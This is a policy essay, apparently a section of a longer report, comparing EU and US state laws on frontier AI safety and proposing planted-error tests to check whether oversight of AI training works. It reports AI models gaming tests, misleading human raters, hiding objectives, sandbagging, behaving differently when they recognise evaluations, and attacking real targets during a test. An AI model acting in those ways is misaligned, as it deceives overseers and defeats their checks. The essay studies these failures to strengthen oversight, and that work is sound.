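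The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show that it complies with the Act in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only its Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Under the Safety and Security chapter, a developer writes a safety framework, sets the levels of risk it will accept, and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before release. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

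| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration January 2027, main duties January 2028 |
| **Required process** | Evaluate models, reduce risks; the Code adds a framework and model reports | Publish and follow a framework; publish a report with each model | As California, in more detail | As California |
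| **Oversight of training** | Describe training methods; signatories also assess risk during development | No specific duty | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| **Incident reports** | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Outside review** | AI Office; outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | None required | None required | Yearly independent audit |
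| **Maximum fine** | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### Where training drops out

The American laws mostly cover what happens after a model has been trained. A framework has to explain how the developer reviews its assessments when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". A developer could satisfy this with a single set of tests on the finished model. No law requires the developer to say who or what judged the model's behaviour during training, how often the human and AI judges disagreed, or what would make the developer stop a training run.

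A framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company will get around "oversight mechanisms". A developer could reasonably address this by describing how it watches for such behaviour in training. That would indirectly make the monitoring binding, because the developer must follow its own framework. But the framework can also say nothing about training, and none of the three laws sets a minimum that would prevent this omission.

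The other route is through incident reports. One of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" is a model using deception to undermine its developer's controls or monitoring. This could happen during training, but it counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Suppose a model in training learns to pass coding tests by altering them, and monitoring detects it. The developer could reasonably conclude that the model deceived nobody and did not materially increase the risk of catastrophe, and so report nothing, even though someone assessing the oversight of training would want to know about the episode.

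European law gets closer. An annex to the Act requires developers to document their training methods, their main design choices, and what the model is "designed to optimise for". Developers must also describe any alignment and fine-tuning, the later stages of training that shape a model's behaviour. The AI Office can ask for these documents. Signatories to the Code must also assess risks throughout a model's life and run lighter tests at trigger points they set themselves, such as a given amount of computing power or a stage of development. A developer that follows the Code should therefore learn something about its model before training ends.

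The developer still might not learn whether its oversight works, because mid-training tests examine the model rather than the raters and monitors used to train it. A model can pass a test for dangerous knowledge while its raters are rewarding persuasive mistakes. The Code gives the AI Office grounds to ask how well the oversight works but doesn't require developers to measure it.

### What the state will be able to count

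California's Office of Emergency Services must publish its first yearly summary of critical safety incidents by January 2027. New York's first report is due a year later and Illinois's a year after that. These reports are the closest thing in the American laws to an outcome measure.

Developers will probably report very few incidents. Apart from deception by a model, an incident counts only if it causes death or injury or amounts to a catastrophe. If thieves copy a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model), the developer doesn't have to report it under these provisions unless somebody is hurt or a catastrophe follows. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments to the bill narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. This spared developers from reporting false alarms, but it also removed most near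 misses, which regulators of other rare disasters rely on. Without them, a report of zero incidents could reflect either excellent safety or good luck that year.

Large developers must also send the states summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, every three months by default. California lets a developer set another reasonable schedule, while in New York the office has to agree to it. The summaries are confidential, which is understandable because they might describe how to defeat a company's defences. But this leaves the state as the only outside reader, and the laws don't specify what it should do about a worrying summary.

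The published model reports will include results of risk assessments. But each developer chooses its own tests and thresholds, so readers can't readily compare results between companies or from year to year. The Toxics Release Inventory had its faults, but facilities all reported their benzene releases in pounds, so readers could compare the amounts.

### Who reads the documents?

In California and Illinois, the reports go to the state emergency management agencies, which know about earthquakes, floods and industrial accidents. New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services and charging large developers for the office's costs. Illinois also charges developers fees to cover administration, so a lack of money for skilled staff need not be the obstacle it was for meat inspection. But none of the three laws requires the agency to employ anyone who understands how to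 train a model, or makes it responsible for judging whether a framework is good.

New York's office does have one advantage in its broader power to make rules. It can make rules to carry out the law and can consider requiring more reporting, including on what happened after an incident. Under California's act, the emergency office can make rules mainly to decide which federal incident rules can stand in for the state's.

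The AI Office has much stronger powers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and ask a developer to reduce a risk or, if necessary, withdraw the model from the market. The FAA also had broad powers over Boeing but didn't know enough about MCAS to use them. The AI Office's effectiveness will therefore depend largely on whom it hires and what they ask for.

Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) lists a section on third-party audits in an earlier version of California's SB 53, but the version that became law does not include it.

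From 2028, each large developer in Illinois must hire an auditor every year. The auditor needs access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety and may see unredacted documents. It must report whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has departed from the requirements, and how strong its internal controls are. The developer can't make payment depend on the findings, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

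Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes are "actually operating as intended". That is roughly right for two of the three kinds of empty compliance. An auditor who reads the internal records should notice if nobody follows the framework, and may notice if the reviews never change a decision. But the auditor checks compliance with the law, which requires only that the framework cover the ten subjects and that the company follow it. A developer that faithfully carries out a bad framework would probably pass. If the framework doesn't cover training, the auditor has no commitments about training to check.

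The audit rules don't provide for back-checks like those in Gujarat, and the developer picks the auditor. Under the European Code, signatories generally have to bring in outside evaluators to test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. Outside tests can reveal a danger that the framework missed, which a compliance audit isn't designed to do.

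Employees are the other source of criticism. California and Illinois forbid developers to punish staff for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but this protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Both states also require large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel for reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's law has no such provisions. The California Legislature removed contractors from its bill, so the state's law does not protect a rater employed by an outside supplier, who may be the first to notice that the instructions reward bad answers.

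### Cheap to break

The largest fine for a first violation in any of the three states is $1 million. California's bill originally allowed $10 million, but legislators cut that to $1 million. A developer with yearly revenue of $10 billion would take in $1 million in less than an hour. Under the AI Act, the same company could face a fine of up to $300 million.

Each state sets the same maximum fine for failing to publish a framework and for failing to follow one. Under the penalty model that explains shelved plans, equal maximums favour paperwork. Anyone can see online that a framework is missing, so the expected fine for not publishing is close to the full $1 million. If outsiders discover one in ten cases where a developer doesn't follow its framework, the expected fine for that is $100,000. If the Illinois audits raise the chance of discovery to one in two, the expected fine would be $500,000,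 which is still less than a large developer would lose by delaying a major release for a day.

This calculation is for a single violation, and a prosecutor might count a breach as several. Bad publicity could also cost a developer far more than the fine, particularly if its customers are banks or governments. A company that lies about its framework breaks a separate rule against materially false or misleading statements, although the rule exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Still, the laws rely heavily on embarrassment, which requires that people who could publicize a breach learn about it.

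A developer can also change the framework instead of breaking it. It has to publish a material change and its reasons within 30 days, so it could apparently raise a danger threshold, release a model that the old threshold would have held back, and explain the change three weeks later. Requiring the explanation before the change takes effect would close this gap with very little added burden.

### What developers have promised so far

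Developers published safety frameworks before the law required it, so outsiders have been able to compare them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

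The researchers calculated a "peer ceiling" by combining the best score any of the twelve companies had achieved on each criterion. This is a more informative benchmark than nuclear power, which a young industry would not be expected to match. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

| | Median | Best practice combined |
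|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20 per cent | 75 per cent |
| Reducing risks | 21 per cent | 54 per cent |
| Identifying risks | 16 per cent | 47 per cent |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17 per cent | 39 per cent |

The gap is widest for governance, where companies could borrow practices from other industries without waiting for a scientific advance. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like an executive in charge of risk. Even the best practices for analyzing risk are weak, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well.

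Stelling and colleagues also found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. No company scored above 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. Most scored close to zero for committing to look for dangers they hadn't already listed. For loss of control, the danger most closely tied to training, companies tended to describe research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they would apply. Some companies weakened commitments in later versions of their frameworks without clearly explaining why.

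These scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company's safety practices may be better or worse than its framework suggests. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, also based the criteria partly on its own earlier proposal, and scoring against them takes some judgement. The finding about vague language matters most for the law, because it doesn't depend much on the scoring scale. A prosecutor can't easily prove that a company broke a promise to "consider" something. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what would count as violating a framework under California's law.

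An early dispute under the California law was over what OpenAI's own framework required. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring extra safeguards for such a model, in case it deceived or worked against its developer. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that those safeguards were needed only if the model could also act on its own over long periods, which OpenAI believed it couldn't.

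This is an allegation, and only the state's attorney general can take it to court. But the dispute could arise only because OpenAI had published a fairly specific commitment. If a company had promised only to take "appropriate measures", its critics could not have pointed to a specific breach. Other companies would learn to write ambiguously if a court read every ambiguity in the developer's favour, and to promise less if it read them all strictly.

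Nobody has yet shown that the frameworks make AI safer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found limited evidence of how well they work in practice. This doesn't mean they have failed, since they are a few years old at most and are meant to prevent rare harms, so a clear result either way would be surprising.

### An audit law that has already been tried

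New York City has required audits of AI since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

Unlike the laws on frontier models, this law specifies which number the auditor must calculate. For each group, by sex and by race or ethnicity, the auditor divides the share of people the tool selects by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool, though it risks a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law.

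For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for these documents, searching as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (less than 5 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 95 per cent did not necessarily break the law. It covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human decisions, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer with no report may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". An employer with a poor ratio has a reason to decide that its tool falls outside the definition, because publishing the ratio could help somebody sue.

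The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection could have found out which it was, but it mostly waited for complaints. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the department's work in December 2025 and found that it had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. Job applicants seldom know that software rejected them, and when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, three-quarters went to the wrong place. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

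The first fine under Local Law 144 is at most $500, and later ones are at most $1,500 each, although they can add up daily. So the city had an outcome measure and independent auditors, but the auditors could do nothing about employers that never hired one, there was little active supervision, and the penalties were small.

The frontier laws avoid some of this. A few developers are much easier to keep track of than all the employers in New York City, and coverage depends on computing power and revenue, which leave less room for interpretation. New York and Illinois will each publish a list of the large developers that have registered. A large developer that published no framework would attract attention immediately. Outsiders can't measure how much computing power went into a model, though, and California's law tells officials who review its definitions to consider whether people other than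 the developer can verify them.

The same difficulty may arise in the decisions the laws leave to the developer, who makes the first judgement on whether an incident is "critical", a change to the framework "material", or a model "substantially modified". A state that receives no incident reports will be in much the same position as the students who found no audits on employers' websites. It will have to investigate, as the Comptroller did, to find out why there are none.

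### The case for disclosure first

Supporters of California's approach can fairly reply that nobody yet knows enough to write the stricter law. The California Legislature said it wanted a "robust and transparent evidence environment" and acknowledged that it might need further legislation as smaller companies' models became more dangerous. If legislators in 2025 had prescribed a method for overseeing training, developers might now be spending money on one that no longer works. That method might also have become entrenched as the accepted standard, as the defence contractors' ethics programmes did.

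Disclosure also lets outsiders check on developers. Stelling and colleagues could score the frameworks, and the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking one, only because the documents were public. Publicity seems to have worked on poultry plants, where contamination fell after the USDA said it would name those with poor *Salmonella* results. In California, a developer that abandons its framework is now breaking the law, not just a voluntary promise as it was before 2026. Even a small fine comes with an official finding that the developer broke the law.

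In the poultry example, the USDA published results that its own staff had measured in the same way at every plant. AI developers instead publish descriptions that they have written themselves, and they are allowed to redact them to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. Readers can tell from these descriptions which company writes the better framework, but it is much harder to tell which one oversees training better. A company that competes on the quality of its framework has no particular reason to improve its oversight.

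Another defence is that modest laws are easier to pass. SB 1047 would have required more but did not become law, while SB 53 did and other states copied it. Illinois added an audit to California's text only nine months after California passed it, which is some evidence that modest laws can lead to stronger ones. SB 53 might also have made stronger laws harder to pass, because companies that have built their compliance departments around a weak standard have a reason to defend it.

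So far, disclosure-first laws look like a reasonable start, but not enough on their own. The next step won't always require a new statute. New York's office could use its rule-making power to ask large developers for a few figures about training, such as how often human reviewers overturned an AI judge's decision and how many warnings led someone to pause a training run. These figures would be easy to misread at first, since a low rate of overturned decisions could mean either that the AI judge is good or that the reviewers are inattentive.

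## How could anyone tell whether required oversight of AI training works?

Suppose a law requires people to review 1 per cent of the judgements that AI systems make while a developer trains a new model. The developer's AI judge scores a million answers, so people have to check 10,000 scores. If 3 per cent of the scores are wrong, those 10,000 include 300 errors. A reviewer who approves every score will be right 97 per cent of the time and catch none of the errors. The developer's records will still show that a qualified person completed every review on time.

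A conscientious reviewer might not reach 97 per cent. Suppose a colleague catches 60 per cent of the errors but also rejects 3 per cent of the correct scores.

| | Approves everything | Reads carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 300 | 0 | 180 |
| Correct scores rejected, out of 9,700 | 0 | 291 |
| Right overall | 97 per cent | 96 per cent |

A developer that ranks reviewers by accuracy or speed will prefer the one who doesn't read. That reviewer never overturns the AI judge, and the other does so about 5 per cent of the time, but a regulator can't interpret those rates without knowing that there are 300 errors. In practice, nobody knows the number of errors before the review, which is supposed to find it out.

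### Planting errors

A planted-error test checks whether reviewers catch mistakes that someone has deliberately added to the material they review. Airports test baggage screeners this way by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. For the training rule, an outside party could change 200 correct scores to wrong ones and mix them into the reviewers' ordinary queue.

If the reviewers catch 60 of the 200 planted errors, their detection rate is 30 per cent. The usual formula for the 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share caught and n is the number planted. Here the margin is about 6 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 24 to 36 per cent, and the reviewers are clearly missing most errors. If they caught 6 of 20 planted errors, the rate would be the same but the margin would be about 20 points, so they might be catching anywhere from about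 10 to 50 per cent of errors.

The formula treats each error as an independent trial. If somebody made all 200 errors with the same ten tricks, the test gives little more information than one with ten errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a test of software that reviews scientific papers, had a similar problem because errors in the same paper aren't independent, so it calculated its margins of error by resampling whole papers.

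The detection rate also shows how much to trust the ordinary reviews. Reviewers who catch 30 per cent of errors will find about 90 of the 300 in their sample, and the developer will conclude that its AI judge is wrong 0.9 per cent of the time. If its plan requires a pause when that figure exceeds 2 per cent, training will continue even though the true figure is 3 per cent. Dividing 0.9 by 0.3 recovers the true figure if planted errors are about as hard to spot as natural ones. This correction matters more than finding the 90 errors, because the other 990,000 scores go into training without human review, and about 29,700 of them are wrong.

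### How hard should the errors be?

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI reviewing systems. The systems found the first set of errors too easily, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting text, such as the sentence in one paper that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The best system caught 71 of the harder errors and the worst caught 30.

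A detection rate therefore means little unless we know how hard the errors were to catch. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* graded its planted errors from subtle to blatant. The strongest systems caught between 57 and 73 per cent of the subtlest errors, while the weakest missed almost all errors, even the blatant ones. A developer that could choose which errors to plant would have a strong incentive to choose blatant ones.

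Seven of Litvak's errors were missed by every system, and all seven were omissions. This is discouraging for reviewers of safety documents, because leaving out a hazard is the easiest way for a firm to shorten its plan. A test for overseers of AI training should therefore include omissions, such as a model's report that leaves out a failed step.

Nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble natural ones. Litvak spread planted errors evenly over many types, but real papers may contain mostly the types that reviewers miss. A developer could reduce this problem by planting mistakes that its reviewers missed in earlier training and that were found later. These would still be a biased sample, because they exclude mistakes that nobody has noticed.

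The test also has to count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch all 200 planted errors. In Litvak's test, one version of the model GPT-5.5 made 704 comments and caught 66 errors, and nobody checked how many of the other comments were right. *To Err Is Human* (2025) does report such a check. Its AI tool caught 60 per cent of 90 planted mistakes in papers on AI, and people who examined 316 of the tool's complaints about other papers confirmed 263. Such checking is slow, which is probably why many tests leave it out.

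### Who knows about the test?

Reviewers will look harder if they know which items are planted, or even that a test is taking place this week. The number of planted errors can also give the test away. Adding 200 errors to the 10,000 scores raises the error rate from 3 per cent to about 5, and people find things more easily when they are more common. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching cluttered images for tools missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

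AI reviewers may have the same tendency. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI model that checked drafts written by another AI, and found that it checked more when told that errors were more common. A test packed with errors will therefore make reviewers look better than they are. Spreading 200 errors over several months of work would help, but the developer would have to wait that long for the result.

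An outside party should plant the errors, for much the same reason that engineering colleges rather than the auditors repeated the readings in Gujarat. It could give the regulator a sealed list of them before the test begins, so nobody can later remove from it the errors reviewers missed. It would need new errors for each test, since anyone who has seen the old ones can prepare for them. Somebody also has to remove the planted scores before they are used to train the model, or it will learn the mistakes.

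### Errors that nobody can recognise

Whoever plants an error has to know that it is one, but they don't need to be able to find similar errors in other people's work, because breaking something is easier than noticing that it is broken. A programmer can remove a security check from a working program even if they couldn't spot a missing check in a stranger's code. In mathematics, a proof-checking program can confirm that an altered proof fails even if no available expert could have found the error.

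But a test can include only the kinds of error that people know how to make. For example, nobody can plant an explanation for a disease that is wrong in a way no specialist would notice. If such errors make up half of the total, reviewers who catch 80 per cent of the planted errors catch only 40 per cent of all errors, and no test will show the difference.

A low score is therefore easier to interpret than a high one. Reviewers who miss 70 per cent of the errors that someone knew how to plant are unlikely to do better on errors that nobody understands. A score of 95 per cent is good evidence that reviewers catch familiar errors, but it becomes less relevant as models take on work that their overseers can't do.

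### Do people catch errors when the law tells them to look?

Governments already require human oversight of AI in many settings, usually without testing whether it works. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies on government use of algorithms for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). The policies assume that people can oversee an algorithm's decisions effectively, but Green found that the research mostly suggests they can't. He argued that such policies create a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm because a person will check its output, and then blame that person when something goes wrong.

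The policies have remained popular. Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review of AI output is still becoming the default safeguard in American rules on government AI. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee AI systems used for purposes such as hiring and credit scoring, and even that overseers be enabled to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

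Telling people about a bias doesn't remove it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI help. They may still have made fewer errors with AI than without it, but the experiment shows that trained people will often accept a wrong answer from a machine even with the scan in front of them.

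Workload probably makes this worse. Green told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that institutions with more to review than they can handle keep approving at the same pace and appear from outside to be working.

*Counting the Bandages* shows with numbers why a reviewer might skip checks. Its AI reviewer could look up figures to check a draft, and its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check took nine lookups, or 27 minutes. That is 4.5 per cent of 10 hours, so the check is worth doing only if more than 4.5 per cent of drafts contain an error. At the 3 per cent error rate in the training example, skipping the check loses an average of 18 minutes, which is less than the 27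 minutes it takes, so a reviewer who considers only these times won't do the full check. If an error does most of its damage to other people, the developer will count it as less than 10 hours and have even less reason to check.

Green's critique applies only partly to AI training. An official who reviews an algorithm's advice on a benefit claim has one case and little time, while a developer can have three people examine the same answer, or discard a doubtful one without harming anybody. The survey also covers only what policies require, and the evidence that people fail at oversight comes from separate research on how they work with algorithms. Nobody seems to have compared similar organisations with and without an oversight rule. Green's remedy still suits training well. It would require an agency to produce evidence that a proposed kind of human oversight works before relying on it.

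### Experiments in which somebody knows the answer

Researchers on scalable oversight have produced evidence of this kind. In a common design, called sandwiching, the AI model knows more than the people supervising it but less than a group of experts. The supervisors judge the model's answers with and without an oversight method, and the researchers check those judgments against the experts' answers to see whether the method makes them more accurate.

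One method is debate, in which two AI models argue for different answers and a person decides who is right. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent when they had no help. But the judges could have understood the stories if they had been given them, and they might do worse when judging a debate about a proof they couldn't follow.

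OpenAI ran a planted-error test on a task very close to real oversight of training. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and record where they were. An AI model trained to criticise code caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless. The critic sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it caught about as many real bugs as the critic did alone and raised fewer false alarms.

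Those raters had presumably done what their employer asked. A rule that required a human rating for every item would have recorded full compliance.

Training a model on approval from such raters can teach it to make wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on human approval and then had people judge the answers in limited time. After the training, people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming, while the models had become little or no better at the tasks. Developers who tracked only the approval rate would have wrongly concluded that the models had improved at the tasks.

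Results like these depend on how far the model is ahead of its overseer. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) tested weaker AI models as overseers of stronger ones in several games, and measured the gap between them on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players. It estimates that an overseer 400 points behind would succeed 52 per cent of the time in a debate, but only 10 per cent of the time when it had to find a back door in code. These are games between AI models, so the exact figures won't apply to a company's raters. But they suggest that a method can work on one kind of task and fail on another, and that a test result from one model shouldn't be relied on for later models.

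### Hiding a flaw in a whole model

Planted scores test the people who review individual judgements. To test whether auditors can tell what a finished model has learned, researchers train a model to have a flaw and see whether the auditors can find it without being told what it is.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) describe such a blind audit at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers and to hide this. Three of the four auditing teams, all with access to the model's weights and training data, discovered the hidden objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model and failed. A test with four teams and one model is too small to show how reliable such audits are, but it gives some reason to doubt an audit in which the developer only lets auditors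 question the model.

Later results were less encouraging. An automated auditor that Anthropic built in 2025 found the same model's flaw in 13 per cent of its attempts, or 42 per cent when it pooled the findings of many attempts. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One of its teams prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team couldn't reliably tell which ones. Further training brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that hadn't been underperforming on purpose, so they could be mistaken for ones that had.

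Including honest models was an important improvement because an audit that uses only flawed models can't show how often auditors would report a flaw in an honest one. Auditors who expect a hidden flaw will also keep looking until something turns up, but real auditors don't know whether there is anything to find.

*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri and colleagues, is larger, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country. The auditors' success depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. Models that learned it from written documents were easier to catch than models that learned it from examples. Several tools that did well when tested alone didn't help the automated auditor that used them. The realism problem is at least as serious here as with planted scores, because a flaw that a model picks up by accident in ordinary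 training may be harder to find than any of these implanted ones.

### When the model recognises the test

An AI model can come to recognise tests without anybody intending it. Volkswagen's diesel cars also detected emissions tests and ran cleaner during them, but engineers had written the software to do that. The bacteria on a beef patty behave the same whether or not an inspector takes a sample.

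Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warned in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to nearly matching American models within a few months.

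Anthropic looks for signs that its models recognise they are being tested, both inside the models and in what they write. Its investigators found that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated an audit as a test, and let that affect a substantive choice, in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that the company gave little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

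In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose shifted its performance in opposite directions.

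*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that added one line to a task, stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of its attempts without the line and 7 per cent with it. The line made hardly any difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 per cent of attempts without it and 53 per cent with it. The work took a few days and covered one task, and the author calls it very tentative. The added line also hinted at what the test measured, so the result fits reasonably well with Hsu and Arnesen's. If peralice's result holds up, a test that gave roughly accurate results for Fable 5.1 gave misleading ones for Fable 5.2.

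Models can also be wrong about being in a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation at UK AISI in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the situation and found that the model often concluded on poor grounds that its targets were simulated. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real. This seems right, since a model that excuses bad behaviour because it believes nothing is real may also do so when that belief is wrong.

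Human reviewers are easier to test with planted errors, because they can't tell a well-planted error from a natural one, and the test can be hidden entirely from the model they oversee. AI reviewers are less reliable test subjects, since they may detect that an error looks artificial. For tests of the model itself, the best available check is probably to compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in similar real work, as OpenAI has started to do. This comparison is possible only after the developer has released the model, or at least begun to use it internally.

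### Methods that stop working

A method of oversight can also lose its value. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this text for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) called this a promising but possibly fragile opportunity. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) concluded from imperfect, indirect measures that models will become harder to monitor this way as they become more intelligent. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported from UK AISI's own testing that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

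If a legislature had required developers in 2025 to monitor models' visible reasoning, it would have chosen one of the best methods at the time. Developers could keep complying for years, with honest staff and complete records, while the method became less effective. Food regulators have never had to plan for this, because a thermometer in a patty plant stays accurate when the beef changes.

Developers could at least report whether a method still works. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must hold for monitoring visible reasoning to be useful, and proposes an indicator for each. The conditions form a chain, so the earliest one in it that fails shows where the problem began. A rule requiring such disclosures would show a regulator when a method is failing, but it would still cover only that method.

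### Requiring detection instead of a method

A law could instead require developers to show that their oversight catches errors, whatever method they use. Coglianese and Crum think performance tests are difficult to apply to general-purpose models because people use the models for so many different things. Requiring proof that oversight catches errors avoids part of this difficulty because it sets a standard for the overseers. Regulators can ask how many known errors a developer's reviewers missed without first agreeing on what a good model is.

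The developer could state in its safety framework which kinds of error its oversight should catch and what share of them, with the law setting a minimum. An outside party would plant errors in the work that reviewers check, whether the reviewers are people, AI systems or both. The developer would publish the detection rate, the false-alarm rate, and the number and difficulty of the planted errors. It would repeat the test for each new model and after any major change in method.

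The law has to specify how many errors to plant as well as the pass mark. If reviewers pass by catching at least half of the planted errors, their chances of passing are as follows.

| Share of errors the reviewers really catch | Chance of passing with 20 errors | Chance of passing with 200 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 24 per cent | Less than 1 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 59 per cent | 53 per cent |
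| 60 per cent | 87 per cent | More than 99 per cent |

In a test with 20 errors, a developer whose reviewers aren't good enough has about a one in four chance of passing. If it can retake the test as often as it likes, it will soon pass.

Catching an error doesn't help if the bad score stays in the training data. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) argues that oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. A detection rate covers only the first two. The outside party should therefore follow some of the planted errors to see whether anyone corrected the score, looked for similar mistakes, or paused training when the plan required it.

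A poor result shouldn't lead to a fine by itself, or developers will push for easier tests. It could instead require the developer to review more of the scores, or to stop using that method for that kind of task, until a new test shows improvement. Fines would be for developers that warn their reviewers, tamper with the sample or ignore the result.

A developer could still game these tests by training its reviewers to spot the kinds of error that outsiders usually plant. Changing the kinds of error from one test to the next would make this harder, and reviewers who learned to find many kinds of planted error would presumably also find more of the errors that occur naturally.

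Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists and experiments as ways to test oversight under the EU's rules. A checklist might cover whether the overseer has been trained and whether there is a stop button. It takes little work to complete, but oversight that doesn't work may still pass. An experiment shows whether overseers notice errors, but it needs specialists, and the result may not apply to another workplace or to the next version of the system. They suggest combining the two, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist result is unclear.

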